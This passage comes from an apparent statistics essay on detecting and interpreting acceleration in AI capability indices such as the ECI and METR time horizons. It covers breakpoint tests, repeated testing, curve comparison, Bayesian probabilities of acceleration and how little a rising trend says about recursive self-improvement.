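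The detection rule explains much of this, because it compares the estimated slope ratio with a fixed number and ignores the ratio's standard error. Shortly after a possible break, the new slope is estimated from only a handful of models and can easily come out at twice the old one by chance. This imprecision probably causes both the quick detections and the frequent false alarms. The fixed threshold also treats nearly identical results differently. On real data, the method estimated a ratio of 1.95 for the April 2024 break, which did not count as a detection because the threshold was 2.

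Breakpoints would also be harder to detect in real series. The simulation had about 60 models a year, whereas Epoch AI's data had 37, and many real changes of pace would be smaller than a doubling. Suppose we knew the old ECI trend exactly, at 15 points a year, and waited until new models were 4.5 points above it, which is three times a standard error of 1.5. That would take less than four months if the pace rose to 30 points a year, but almost eleven if it rose to 20.

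### Checking after every release

Anyone watching for acceleration will want to rerun the test whenever a new model comes out, but each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Repeated tests of one growing series share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly. In the simplest case, where an analyst tests whether an average differs from zero after each equal batch of data, the chance of a false alarm is about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

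The crudest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned tests. With twelve tests, each gets about 0.4%, which raises the threshold for a normal test statistic from 1.96 to about 2.9. This is stricter than necessary because the tests overlap. Group sequential methods account for the overlap, and can also require very strong evidence at the early tests and less at the later ones.

Vera-Valdés used simulation to set one threshold for a whole sequence of tests. The method tests for curvature in temperatures from 1970 to 1990, then adds a month of data and tests again until the end of 2025, for a total of 432 tests. To find the threshold, it fits a trend with no curvature and creates artificial series by randomly flipping the signs of the residuals in ten-month blocks, which preserves some of their correlation. It runs all 432 tests on each artificial series and keeps the largest test statistic.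 It then chooses a threshold that 95% of these maximums fall below, which limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole sequence to about 5%. With this correction and a slowly steepening curve, acceleration first became detectable in mid-2023 in one temperature dataset, in late 2023 in a second and in mid-2024 in a third, but was not yet detectable in the remaining two by the end of 2025. Using the first uncorrected p-value below 5% would have given dates that were too early.

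The same procedure would work for AI models, with a test after each release instead of each month. It needs a planned end date because the threshold covers a fixed number of tests.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, can run indefinitely. For each new frontier record, the analyst measures how many standard errors it lies above the old trend, adds this number to a running total, and subtracts an allowance of, say, 0.5. If the total falls below zero, it is reset to zero. If the next four records are 0.3, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.4 standard errors above the trend, the total goes to 0, 0.7, 1.7 and 2.6. With a threshold of 2, the fourth record triggers the alarm, although none was remarkable on its own.

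If the old trend continues and the errors are independent and normal, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 40 records, or every seven years at the recent rate of five or six records a year. If new records are on average one standard error above the old trend, the alarm takes four or five records to go off, which is most of a year. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. An error in the old trend would undermine the rule more seriously, because every later record would seem too high or too low by a growing amount.

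## Comparing curve shapes by how well they predict

A trend could have many shapes besides a broken line. An analyst can't choose between them by how closely they fit past scores, because a curve with more adjustable parameters can nearly always fit more closely. For example, a quadratic with *c* = 0 is a straight line, so the best quadratic fits any data at least as well as the best line. A curve with as many parameters as there are scores can pass through every score, which means it fits the errors in the scores as well as the trend.

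On the ECI, for example, six models set frontier records from September 2024 to August 2025, ending with GPT-5. Suppose we fit a line and a quadratic to Epoch AI's September 2026 scores for those six models, then use each curve to forecast the four records set in the following six months.

| | Typical miss on the six fitted records | Typical miss on the next four |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
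| Quadratic | 0.8 points | 2.7 points |

The quadratic fits the past data slightly better than the line but predicts later scores much worse. OpenAI's o1 scored above the line in December 2024, so the best quadratic bends downwards and flattens out soon after the data end. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 points in early February 2026. The quadratic forecasts 152.3 for that date, and the line forecasts 157.3.

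### Penalties for extra parameters

Information criteria correct for flexibility by adding a penalty for each parameter. For a least-squares fit with *k* parameters, *n* scores and a sum of squared misses RSS, the two usual criteria are:

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

BIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

With 18 scores, an extra parameter has to reduce the sum of squared errors by about 11% to improve the AIC and 15% to improve the BIC. A parameter that describes nothing real reduces it by about 6% on average. If the errors are independent and normal, such a parameter will still pass the AIC's threshold by chance about one time in five, and the BIC's about one time in eight.

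The penalties are least reliable in short series. In the six-record example, the quadratic reduces the squared misses by 29% and scores slightly better than the line on both criteria, although the line predicts better. The line scores better on AICc, a version of the AIC for small samples.

Penalties for complexity don't correct for fitting the curves to different quantities. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* reports a mean squared error of 27 for its S-curve on METR's time horizons, against 340 for METR's exponential. But the S-curve was fitted by minimizing errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms. A fit to logarithms treats a miss of 4 minutes on an 8-minute horizon like a miss of 80 minutes on a 160-minute one, so it will usually have a larger error when scored in minutes. The paper's two-part model with exponential growth includes METR's exponential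 as a special case and should therefore fit at least as well, but its error is 2,875 because the paper fitted it to passes and failures on tasks. The paper says that its comparison with METR's curve is not rigorous.

The forum post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* originally made the same mistake. It reported that a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, had a third of the exponential's squared error. A reader, gjm, noticed that the post had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms. When gjm fitted both to the time horizons, the total error was 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for a hyperbola of the steeper kind the post favoured. The post's author confirmed the mistake and added a correction.

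### Predicting data left out of the fit

A more direct check is to hide some of the data, fit each curve to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden part. Fitting a curve to random errors doesn't improve these predictions, because the hidden scores have different errors.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used this check on METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve for each AI model, but these curves predicted hidden results no better than straight lines with a common slope. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted one flexible curve to the combined results of all 26 models, and it predicted hidden results better than the straight lines did.

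Their curve is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Steady gains in ability would therefore raise the time horizon quickly through the flat part and more slowly afterwards. The leading models crossed most of the flat part between GPT-4 and o1, but their time horizons then grew even faster. The flat part therefore can't explain the later speed-up, and correcting for it would make the speed-up larger.

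Hiding random results tests whether a curve can fill gaps in the data, but someone worried about acceleration wants to know whether it can predict future scores. Expanding-window validation tests this by hiding only the latest results. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest scores, predicts the later ones, adds the next score to the fitted data, and repeats until there are no later scores to predict.

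### Epoch AI's study of April 2026

Epoch AI used expanding windows to compare eight curves on four measures of capability. Two of the measures were the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the kind of S-curve that underlies the ECI. One of these, a mathematics index, combines results on individual questions from several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and a set of mock competition problems, and uses the same two reference scores as the ECI.

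The last measure is an index of results on WeirdML, where some questions can be answered partly by guessing and others have a ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI adjusted for both before fitting the curves. If guessing gets 20% on a question and the ceiling is 90%, an accuracy of 55% counts as (55 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 50%.

Epoch AI fitted these curves by least squares, with *t* in years from the start of each series:

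| Curve | Formula | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group, with a possible jump between them |
| Broken line | A line with one breakpoint, if the BIC favours it | Constant before and after the break |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*), *c* ≥ 0 | Rises by less each year |
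| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*², *c* ≥ 0 | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)ᵖ, *p* > 1 | Rises in a way that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*ᶜᵗ, *c* > 0 | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

The first round used models released up to June 2024 for the ECI, January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. These dates were late enough to give every curve at least four or five points. In each round, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It chose the six-month error as its main criterion in advance so that it could not pick whichever period favoured a particular curve. Six months is long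 enough to be a real forecast, but short enough to allow several rounds with only a few years of data.

Epoch AI repeated this for each of its four ways of preparing the data: frontier records, named releases, the daily maximum and daily interpolation. It scored the first two both per release and per day, because a per-release average gives more weight to months with many releases. This produced six rankings of the eight curves for each of the four measures, or 24 in all.

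Epoch AI then checked how easily each ranking changed. For series of releases, it dropped one observation at a time, and for daily series it dropped one continuous tenth at a time. A curve joined the "best-performing" set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. With fewer than 20 releases, a curve qualified if dropping just one model put it ahead of the winner. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

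### Three measures with a speed-up and one without

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, curves that allowed for acceleration predicted better than a single straight line since 2023. The reasoning split did best across these three, showing a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and then a trend about two to three times as steep. On any single measure, though, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise rate of growth. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

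The agreement between the four ways of preparing the data is weaker evidence than agreement across 24 independent rankings would be. All six rankings for a measure come from largely the same models, and the ECI includes some of the same mathematics results as the mathematics index. The rounds also overlap. Only three full, non-overlapping six-month periods fit between June 2024 and the study's publication, so one unusual half-year could affect many of the rounds.

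The forecasts also used information that was not available in June 2024. An analyst then would have had different ECI scores, because results on later benchmarks have changed the estimates for old models. The analyst would also not have thought of fitting a separate line for reasoning models, which did not exist yet. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves after reasoning models had appeared, which gives the split an advantage that errors calculated on past data cannot correct for.

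Epoch AI's own main reservation is that the three measures that show a speed-up consist largely of programming and mathematics, so progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. WeirdML, which also involves programming, is weak evidence either way because its series is short.

### What the constraint on curvature hides

Because *c* cannot be negative, the quadratic that best fits a slowing series is a straight line, so the quadratic and linear models predict equally well. If a series is rising, the power law, exponential and hyperbola can only speed up. Only the broken line and the reasoning split can slow down later, and no candidate levels off like an S-curve.

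In the six-record example, this rule would have turned the quadratic into the line and halved the typical error of its forecasts. But it also means that when the straight line predicts best, as it did for WeirdML, the result doesn't rule out any of the slowdowns that a smooth curve with a negative *c* could have shown. WeirdML's result is therefore best read as a failure to find acceleration.

Adding an S-curve to the candidates would not settle whether progress is slowing, because the curve's midpoint, where growth starts to slow, depends heavily on the model it is part of. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a single S-curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2025. In the two-part version, the midpoint is in November 2024 for basic ability and June 2026 for reasoning. METR had fitted an S-curve to an earlier set of time horizons and found a midpoint far in the future.

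### A description of the change, not its cause

The reasoning split predicts well, but this doesn't prove that reasoning caused the speed-up. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, models began to work through problems in written steps, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct results), and models used more computing power to answer each question. A split between reasoning and other models separates the periods before and after all three changes, so it would predict well whichever of them mattered most.

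The label also soon indicates little more than a model's release date. In its September 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI counted every model released after GPT-4.5, in February 2025, as a reasoning model, so there are no later non-reasoning models for comparison. The line for non-reasoning models extends the old trend, but nobody can observe how those models would have improved if companies had kept developing them.

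### Curves that agree until they don't

Suppose an index starts at 100 and stands at 110 after one year and 130 after two. The exponential 90 + 10 · 2ᵗ and the hyperbola 70 + 120/(4 − *t*) both pass through all three points.

| Years | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 104.1 | 104.3 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 1.5 | 118.3 | 118.0 |
| 2 | 130 | 130 |
| 2.5 | 146.6 | 150 |
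| 3 | 170 | 190 |
| 3.5 | 203 | 310 |
| 4 | 250 | infinite |

For the first two years, the curves differ by at most a third of a point, far less than the error in a typical ECI score. Fitting them to data from those two years couldn't distinguish them, and neither could AIC or BIC, because the curves have the same number of parameters. Six months later, they differ by 3.4 points. A score for one new model, with a standard error of 1.5 points, would only begin to show that difference. After three years, the curves differ by 20 points.

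*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve to the trend in AI ability underlying METR's time-horizon results. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. On average, the line reached a time horizon of one month in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027. They reached 125 years in July 2032 and December 2029, respectively. The S-curve almost never reached even one month. The paper also fitted a curve that becomes infinite on a finite date, but the data barely changed the probabilities assigned to possible dates beforehand.

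The predicted date on which capability becomes infinite depends mostly on the chosen formula. In *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, the time horizon is proportional to 1/(*t*₀ − *t*)^*q*, so it becomes infinite at *t*₀. Raising *q* from 1 to 5 moves *t*₀ from November 2025 to December 2027. The dates for *q* = 1, 2 and 3 have passed, but the best models' time horizons in November 2026 were about a working week.

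New models provide a stronger test than any reanalysis of old ones, as long as the forecast is recorded in advance. Epoch AI's follow-up made such a forecast by extending its straight line for reasoning models and calculating a 90% prediction interval for the next frontier record. It refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the ECI and allowed for the scatter of models around each line. We can compare its forecasts with those of the quadratic fitted to all 18 records since GPT-4.

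| Date | Epoch AI's line | 90% prediction interval | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2026 | 167.7 | 164.2 to 173.7 | 173.2 |
| 1 January 2027 | 170.0 | 166.2 to 176.4 | 176.9 |

In November, a record exactly on the quadratic would still have been compatible with the line. By January, the quadratic is just outside the line's interval, so one new record could be evidence against steady progress, though several in a row would be much stronger evidence.

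Checking these forecasts also requires comparable scores. Epoch AI named Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the index's top models about two weeks after it changed its method in November. If the new method scores a model differently from the old one, the gap between the model's new score and the forecast combines a change in AI progress with a change in measurement. The safest comparison would score both new models with the old method.

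## What a posterior probability of non-negative acceleration says

Forecast errors can rank curves, but they don't tell us how probable it is that progress is speeding up. A Bayesian analysis can, by calculating the posterior probability of non-negative acceleration:

P(acceleration ≥ 0 | data, model, prior)

The bar means "given". The data are the capability scores and their dates, and the model specifies the possible curves and the distribution of the errors. The prior assigns probabilities to the possible accelerations before the data are taken into account.

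### Calculating the probability

Suppose an analyst fits a quadratic, which has a single acceleration, and the errors are normal with a known size. The simplest prior is flat, meaning that it treats every acceleration as equally plausible, however large or negative. The posterior is then a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and its standard deviation is the standard error. The share of it above zero is:

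P = Φ(estimate / standard error)

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Eight models released over one year give a standard error of about 11 points/year². If the estimated acceleration is 10 points/year², the ratio of estimate to standard error is 0.91, and the posterior probability of non-negative acceleration is Φ(0.91) = 0.82.

In this simple case, the posterior probability of non-negative acceleration (0.82) and the one-sided *p*-value (0.18) always add up to 1. The *p*-value is the probability that a steady trend would produce an estimate of 10 or more by chance, whereas the posterior probability is the probability, given the data, that the trend is steady or accelerating. Few researchers would call a *p*-value of 0.18 a finding, so a posterior probability of 0.82 from the same data is not strong evidence of acceleration.

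A flat prior also has strange consequences. In this example it leaves a 14% probability that acceleration exceeds 22 points/year², which would take the speed from 14 points a year to more than 36 within a year. An analyst who finds that far-fetched could use a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation *τ*. If *s* is the standard error, the posterior has:

mean = estimate · *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²)

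P = Φ((estimate/*s*) · *τ*/√(*τ*² + *s*²))

With *τ* = 5, the posterior mean is only 1.7 points/year² and the probability of non-negative acceleration falls to 0.65.

### What the prior contributes

The next table uses the same estimate, 10 with a standard error of 11, under six priors.

| Centre of prior (points/year²) | Standard deviation of prior | Probability before the data | Probability after the data |
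|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat) | Infinite | Undefined | 0.82 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| −2.5 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

An analyst whose prior favoured a speed-up ends with a posterior probability of 0.80, and one whose prior favoured a slowdown ends with 0.47. Most of that gap was already present in their priors.

People have reasons both to expect acceleration and to doubt it. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR accepts that there is a good argument for eventual growth faster than exponential, because artificial general intelligence would have an infinite time horizon. It adds that the timelines model from AI Futures, a forecasting group, is highly sensitive to how much faster that growth is, and that there is little data on this. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, argues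 that the data don't support exponential growth even over short periods. Someone could use either argument to justify the centre of their prior, and eight scores from a single year would do little to correct it.

As the standard error grows, the posterior probability of non-negative acceleration approaches its prior value, which is 0.5 for a prior symmetric around zero. Under such a prior, an estimate of exactly zero also gives 0.5, however small the standard error. So 0.5 can mean that the analyst has learned almost nothing about acceleration, or that the analyst knows it is very close to zero. The standard deviation of the posterior would distinguish these cases.

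### A precedent from public health

*Quantifying the Trendiness of Trends* (Jensen and Ekstrøm, 2019) defines a similar probability for the first derivative, called the Trend Direction Index. It is the probability that the underlying trend is rising at a given date, given the data. The paper models the trend as a Gaussian process, so the slope at each date has a normal posterior, and the index is Φ(mean slope / standard deviation of the slope). The paper also derives the posterior of the second derivative, so replacing slope with acceleration in the formula gives the probability of non-negative acceleration at any date. This requires a covariance function that produces curves smooth enough to have a second derivative, which rules out one common choice, the Matérn 3/2.

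Jensen and Ekstrøm applied the index to a report in Danish newspapers that the share of smokers had risen for the first time in two decades, based on yearly surveys up to 2018. They found a 95.24% probability that the share was rising at the end of 2018. They calculated this using the single best-fitting value for each of the Gaussian process's settings, such as its length scale. When they gave the settings priors and averaged over them, the index itself became uncertain, with a median of 93.32% and a 95% interval from 82.15% to 98.86%.

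The two calculations differed much more for an apparent upturn around 2006. The best-fitting settings gave an 86% probability that smoking was rising then. The full analysis gave a median probability of 79%, but with an interval from 1% to 98%, so there was no good reason to believe in the upturn. The surveys provided about 20 yearly values, and the ECI has roughly as many frontier records since GPT-4. Acceleration is harder to estimate than slope, so an analysis of the ECI that fixes the settings at their best-fitting values could understate the uncertainty even more.

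No published analysis of an AI capability series seems to report a probability of non-negative acceleration. Epoch AI ranked curves by their forecasts, and METR gave a confidence interval for Anthropic's slope ratio. The closest analysis is a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. One of its curves, a power law, allows time horizons to grow faster or slower than exponentially, and its posterior counts against slower-than-exponential growth. This holds only if the power law is the right kind of curve. The author also didn't check how the results depend on the priors, though they expected the amount of data to limit the priors' effect. The probabilities calculated here for AI models are therefore illustrations of the method.

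### Sign without size

The probability depends on the ratio of the estimate to its standard error, so an acceleration of 10 with a standard error of 11 gives the same probability, 0.82, as an acceleration of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.11. A small acceleration can give a higher probability than a large one if it is estimated precisely enough.

Jensen and Ekstrøm encountered this problem with new COVID-19 cases in Italy. In late May 2020, after a long decline, their index rose back to 54%. They pointed out that the index reflects the sign of a trend and not its size, and that cases might just have been levelling off.

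They propose replacing zero with a threshold *u* and calculating the probability that the slope exceeds *u*. For acceleration with a flat prior, this probability is Φ((estimate − *u*)/standard error). The threshold should be large enough to matter for a decision. An acceleration of 5 points/year² would raise a speed of 14 points/year to 19 in one year and double it in less than three.

| Estimate and standard error (points/year²) | Probability of 0 or more | Probability of more than 2 | Probability of more than 5 |
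|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ± 11 (eight models in one year) | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| 2.6 ± 2.5 (ECI records since September 2024) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| 1 ± 0.4 (a long, precise series) | 0.99 | 0.01 | Below 0.001 |

The series rank in the opposite order in the last column of probabilities from the first. The third series is almost certainly accelerating, but too slowly to affect most plans. The first series might be accelerating very fast, mainly because eight models are too few to rule that out.

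The probability that acceleration exceeds a threshold can depend even more on the prior. With the normal prior of standard deviation 5, the first series has a 24% probability of an acceleration above 5, down from 68%. An analyst who reports such a probability should give it for at least two priors.

A confidence interval shows the size of an acceleration more directly than the probability that it is non-negative. METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's slope ratio, as thezvi quotes it, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Every value in that range means a speed-up, so the probability of acceleration would be close to 1 and would add almost nothing. Whether the ratio is 1.5 or 2.8 matters a great deal to a company trying to prepare.

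### Giving a steady trend its own probability

A steady trend has zero acceleration, and zero is non-negative. The statement "acceleration is probably non-negative" is therefore true of a steady trend, although many readers would take it to mean that progress is speeding up.

The formulas so far use a smooth prior, which gives no probability to any single value of acceleration, including zero. Non-negative and positive acceleration therefore have the same probability, and no amount of data can lead to the conclusion that a trend is exactly steady.

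High values are also fairly common when the trend is steady. With a flat prior and a true acceleration of zero, the calculated probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds 0.9 one time in ten and 0.95 one time in twenty, and an analyst who recalculates it after every release will see such values more often. With a standard error of 11, a true acceleration of 5 would produce a value above 0.9 only 20% of the time. A value above 0.9 should therefore only double the odds of an acceleration of 5 over a steady trend, which raises a 50% probability to about 67%.

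A Bayesian could object that the posterior isn't designed to limit false alarms under one particular trend. If true accelerations vary from series to series as the prior describes, nine out of ten series that receive a value of 0.9 will have non-negative acceleration. This is a good defence of a carefully chosen prior but not of the flat one, because no collection of real series has accelerations spread evenly from minus infinity to infinity.

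If an analyst thinks a steady trend is a serious possibility, the prior should give it a nonzero probability. One way is to put half the prior probability on an acceleration of exactly zero and spread the other half over a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one of these two hypotheses divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds.

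For the estimate of 10 with a standard error of 11, the Bayes factor for a changing speed against a steady one is 0.98, so the data are about equally likely under both hypotheses.

| | Before the data | After the data |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration is negative | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Acceleration is zero | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Acceleration is positive | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Acceleration is zero or positive | 0.75 | 0.83 |

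The same analyst could truthfully announce an 83% probability of non-negative acceleration or a 32% probability that progress is speeding up.

Better data would help distinguish a speed-up from a steady trend, though less than a flat prior suggests. Fifteen models over two years would give a standard error of 2.3. If the estimate were 5, the flat prior would give a 0.985 probability of non-negative acceleration. If we instead compare a speed-up with a steady trend, using only the positive half of the normal prior for the speed-up, the Bayes factor is 5.7. That would raise the probability of a speed-up from 50% to 85%, or from 20% to 59%.

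The width of the prior affects a Bayes factor in a way that may be surprising.

| Standard deviation of prior (points/year²) | Probability of non-negative acceleration, smooth prior | Bayes factor for a speed-up against a steady trend |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

As the prior gets wider, the probability in the middle column levels off, while the Bayes factor peaks and then falls. Under a wide prior, a speed-up would probably be very large, perhaps 40 points/year², and an estimate of 5 fits that prediction poorly. As the prior becomes flat, the Bayes factor approaches zero for any estimate, so the comparison always favors steady progress. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. An analyst therefore has to specify how large a speed-up would plausibly be before testing for one.

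The main objection to this approach is that no real trend has an acceleration of exactly zero, so half the prior probability goes to something we know to be false. In practice, zero can stand for a narrow range around it. If accelerations between −0.2 and 0.2 count as steady and the standard error is 2.3, the data can't distinguish them from zero. The objection gets stronger as series get longer and standard errors shrink, and the analyst should then specify the range explicitly.

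The BIC gives a rough Bayes factor without an explicit prior. If one model's BIC is lower by Δ, the Bayes factor in its favour is about e^(Δ/2). Adding the April 2024 breakpoint lowered the BIC of Epoch AI's fit by 3.4, which implies a Bayes factor of about 5.5 in favour of a change of pace. Like the BIC itself, this figure doesn't account for the search over breakpoint dates.

### Averaging over curves

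A posterior probability can be very close to 1 because the model is wrong. A quadratic fitted to all 18 ECI records since GPT-4 has an acceleration of 5.0, with a standard error of about 2 after allowing for correlated errors. With a flat prior, this gives a 99% probability of non-negative acceleration. But the curve overstates the recent speed. The 99% figure assumes that the trend is quadratic, and the calculation does not test that assumption.

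Bayesian model averaging includes this uncertainty. The analyst gives each curve a weight, multiplies the weight by that curve's probability of acceleration, and adds up the results. Suppose three curves describe a series, with these weights:

| Curve | Weight | Probability that acceleration is now zero or more | Probability that it is now positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
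| Broken line with a bend in the past | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| S-curve past its midpoint | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Requiring acceleration to be positive rather than non-negative again halves the posterior probability, this time because the broken line has constant speed, and so zero acceleration, on both sides of the bend.

In a fully Bayesian analysis, each curve's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability it gave to the data. Stacking instead chooses the weights that make the combined forecasts of held-out data as accurate as possible. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, used stacking in a forum comment on the reanalysis of METR's results. A trend with a bend in early 2024 got 64% of the weight, and a straight line got the rest. Korenblit called this "a lean, not a clear win", because the two fitted almost equally well. Stacking weights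 measure how useful each curve is in a combined forecast, so the 64% isn't the probability that the trend bent.

When several curves predict the data equally well, their posterior weights stay close to the analyst's prior weights. The reanalysis describes a reader who believes in growth faster than exponential and divides the weight equally between a quadratic and a power law. That is a reasonable way to get a range of forecast dates, but it can't test for acceleration, because the reader has already assumed it. The S-curve in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* raises a similar problem for claims of a slowdown. It levels off only if no new breakthrough arrives, so its weight is mostly a judgement about future research, which past scores can't settle.

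### One date or a whole period

A quadratic trend has the same acceleration at every date. In more flexible models acceleration can change over time, so "progress is accelerating" could mean that the trend is accelerating today, that it accelerated throughout the past two years, or that progress is faster now than it was two years ago. Each of these claims has its own probability. For example, if the trend bent upward in early 2024 and has been straight since, progress is faster now than in 2023, but the acceleration today is zero.

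Acceleration can be highly probable at each date but much less probable throughout the period. Suppose it is positive with probability 0.9 at each of five dates. If the five are independent, the probability that it is positive at all of them is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. With other forms of dependence, it can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. Acceleration at neighbouring dates on a smooth curve is strongly correlated, so the probability is usually towards the upper end of that range. The analyst can estimate it by drawing thousands of curves from the posterior and calculating the fraction that accelerate throughout.

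Jensen and Ekstrøm define the Expected Trend Instability as the expected number of times a trend changes direction over a period. They estimated it at 3.68 for Danish smoking over 20 years and 1.39 over the last ten. This number is an upper limit on the probability of at least one change. We could apply the same idea to acceleration by taking one more derivative. If acceleration is positive at the end of a period with probability 0.9, and the expected number of sign changes is 0.2, then the probability that it was positive throughout is at least 0.7.

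Forecasts need even more care because the prior has more influence after the last observation. With a constant average trend and no strong information about the future, the Trend Direction Index drifts towards 50%. The probability of non-negative acceleration does too if the prior on acceleration is symmetric around zero. A probability of 0.9 for today might therefore be 0.6 for a year from now, without any evidence that acceleration will fade.

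### Priors that rule out a slowdown

If the analyst constrains the coefficient *c* of a quadratic to be zero or more, as Epoch AI did in the version it used for forecasting, that choice alone makes the posterior probability of non-negative acceleration 1, whatever the scores are.

The constraint also changes the estimated size of the acceleration. Suppose the estimated acceleration is −10 points/year² with a standard error of 11, which looks more like a slowdown than a speed-up. With a prior that is flat above zero and excludes negative values, the posterior mean is about +6, and there is nearly an even chance that acceleration exceeds 5. The posterior mean is positive because the prior leaves only the positive values that the data couldn't exclude.

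An analyst may have a good reason to constrain acceleration to be non-negative, such as a theory in which progress can't slow down during the period. The useful quantity is then the posterior probability that acceleration is near zero. A Bayes factor comparing acceleration with a steady trend still works with a one-sided prior, and it can favour the steady trend.

### Acceleration is not self-improvement

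None of these probabilities is the probability of recursive self-improvement, because a series of scores doesn't show what caused its acceleration. Estimating that probability requires a model of how AI research works, which can produce a similar-looking number. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress that continues with fixed computing power and human labour. This acceleration occurred in 49% of simulations with randomly drawn inputs.

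This 49% comes from Tadepalli's model, not from the curvature of a capability series. In the model, capability gains let AI take over a larger share of research tasks, while efficiency gains produce more research per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. Capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough, and neither can replace the other. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, more than all other inputs combined. Adding more models to the ECI would narrow the posterior for acceleration, but it would do little to reduce uncertainty about how much computing power each unit of AI research needs.

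## Why a rising trend is weak evidence of recursive self-improvement

Evidence favours a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely under that hypothesis than under its rivals. The hypothesis here is that a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, already produces a substantial part of AI progress. The rival is that people, money and computer chips still produce nearly all of it. Test scores rose for years before AI models could help much with research, so we would expect them to rise under either hypothesis. Acceleration is more informative, because a feedback loop gives a reason to expect it.

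| Observation | Probability with a strong loop | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability is rising | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 20.3% |
| Capability is accelerating | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% |

The likelihood ratio is low mainly because acceleration has a probability of 0.3 even without a self-improvement loop. Raising the probability of acceleration under a strong loop from 0.8 to 1 would only increase the ratio from 2.7 to 3.3, while lowering the 0.3 to 0.1 would increase it to 8. Showing that AI is improving itself therefore requires ruling out other causes of acceleration.

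The method used to detect acceleration can also be wrong. With 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, it detects acceleration with probability 0.65 if there is a strong loop and 0.275 if there isn't, so the ratio of these probabilities falls to 2.4. With the 38% false alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found in their simulations, the ratio falls to 1.4, and a detection would raise a 20% prior probability of a strong loop to only 26%.

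### One growth rate, several unknowns

A simple model of research helps explain why scores alone can't separate the causes. Let *A* be capability on a scale with meaningful ratios, like the time horizon, and let *g* be its growth rate. An index like the ECI behaves roughly like the logarithm of *A*, so *g* corresponds to the index's speed. The model is:

*g* = *θL*^*λ* · *A*^(*φλ* − *β*)

*L* stands for the research inputs that a company buys, mainly staff and computing power. The exponent *λ* determines how much faster research goes when inputs grow, and it is usually below 1 because people duplicate each other's work. *β* determines how quickly improvements get harder to find as capability rises. AI of capability *A* multiplies the effective research inputs by *A*^*φ*, so *φ* measures the strength of the feedback. *θ* covers everything else, such as how fruitful current methods are.

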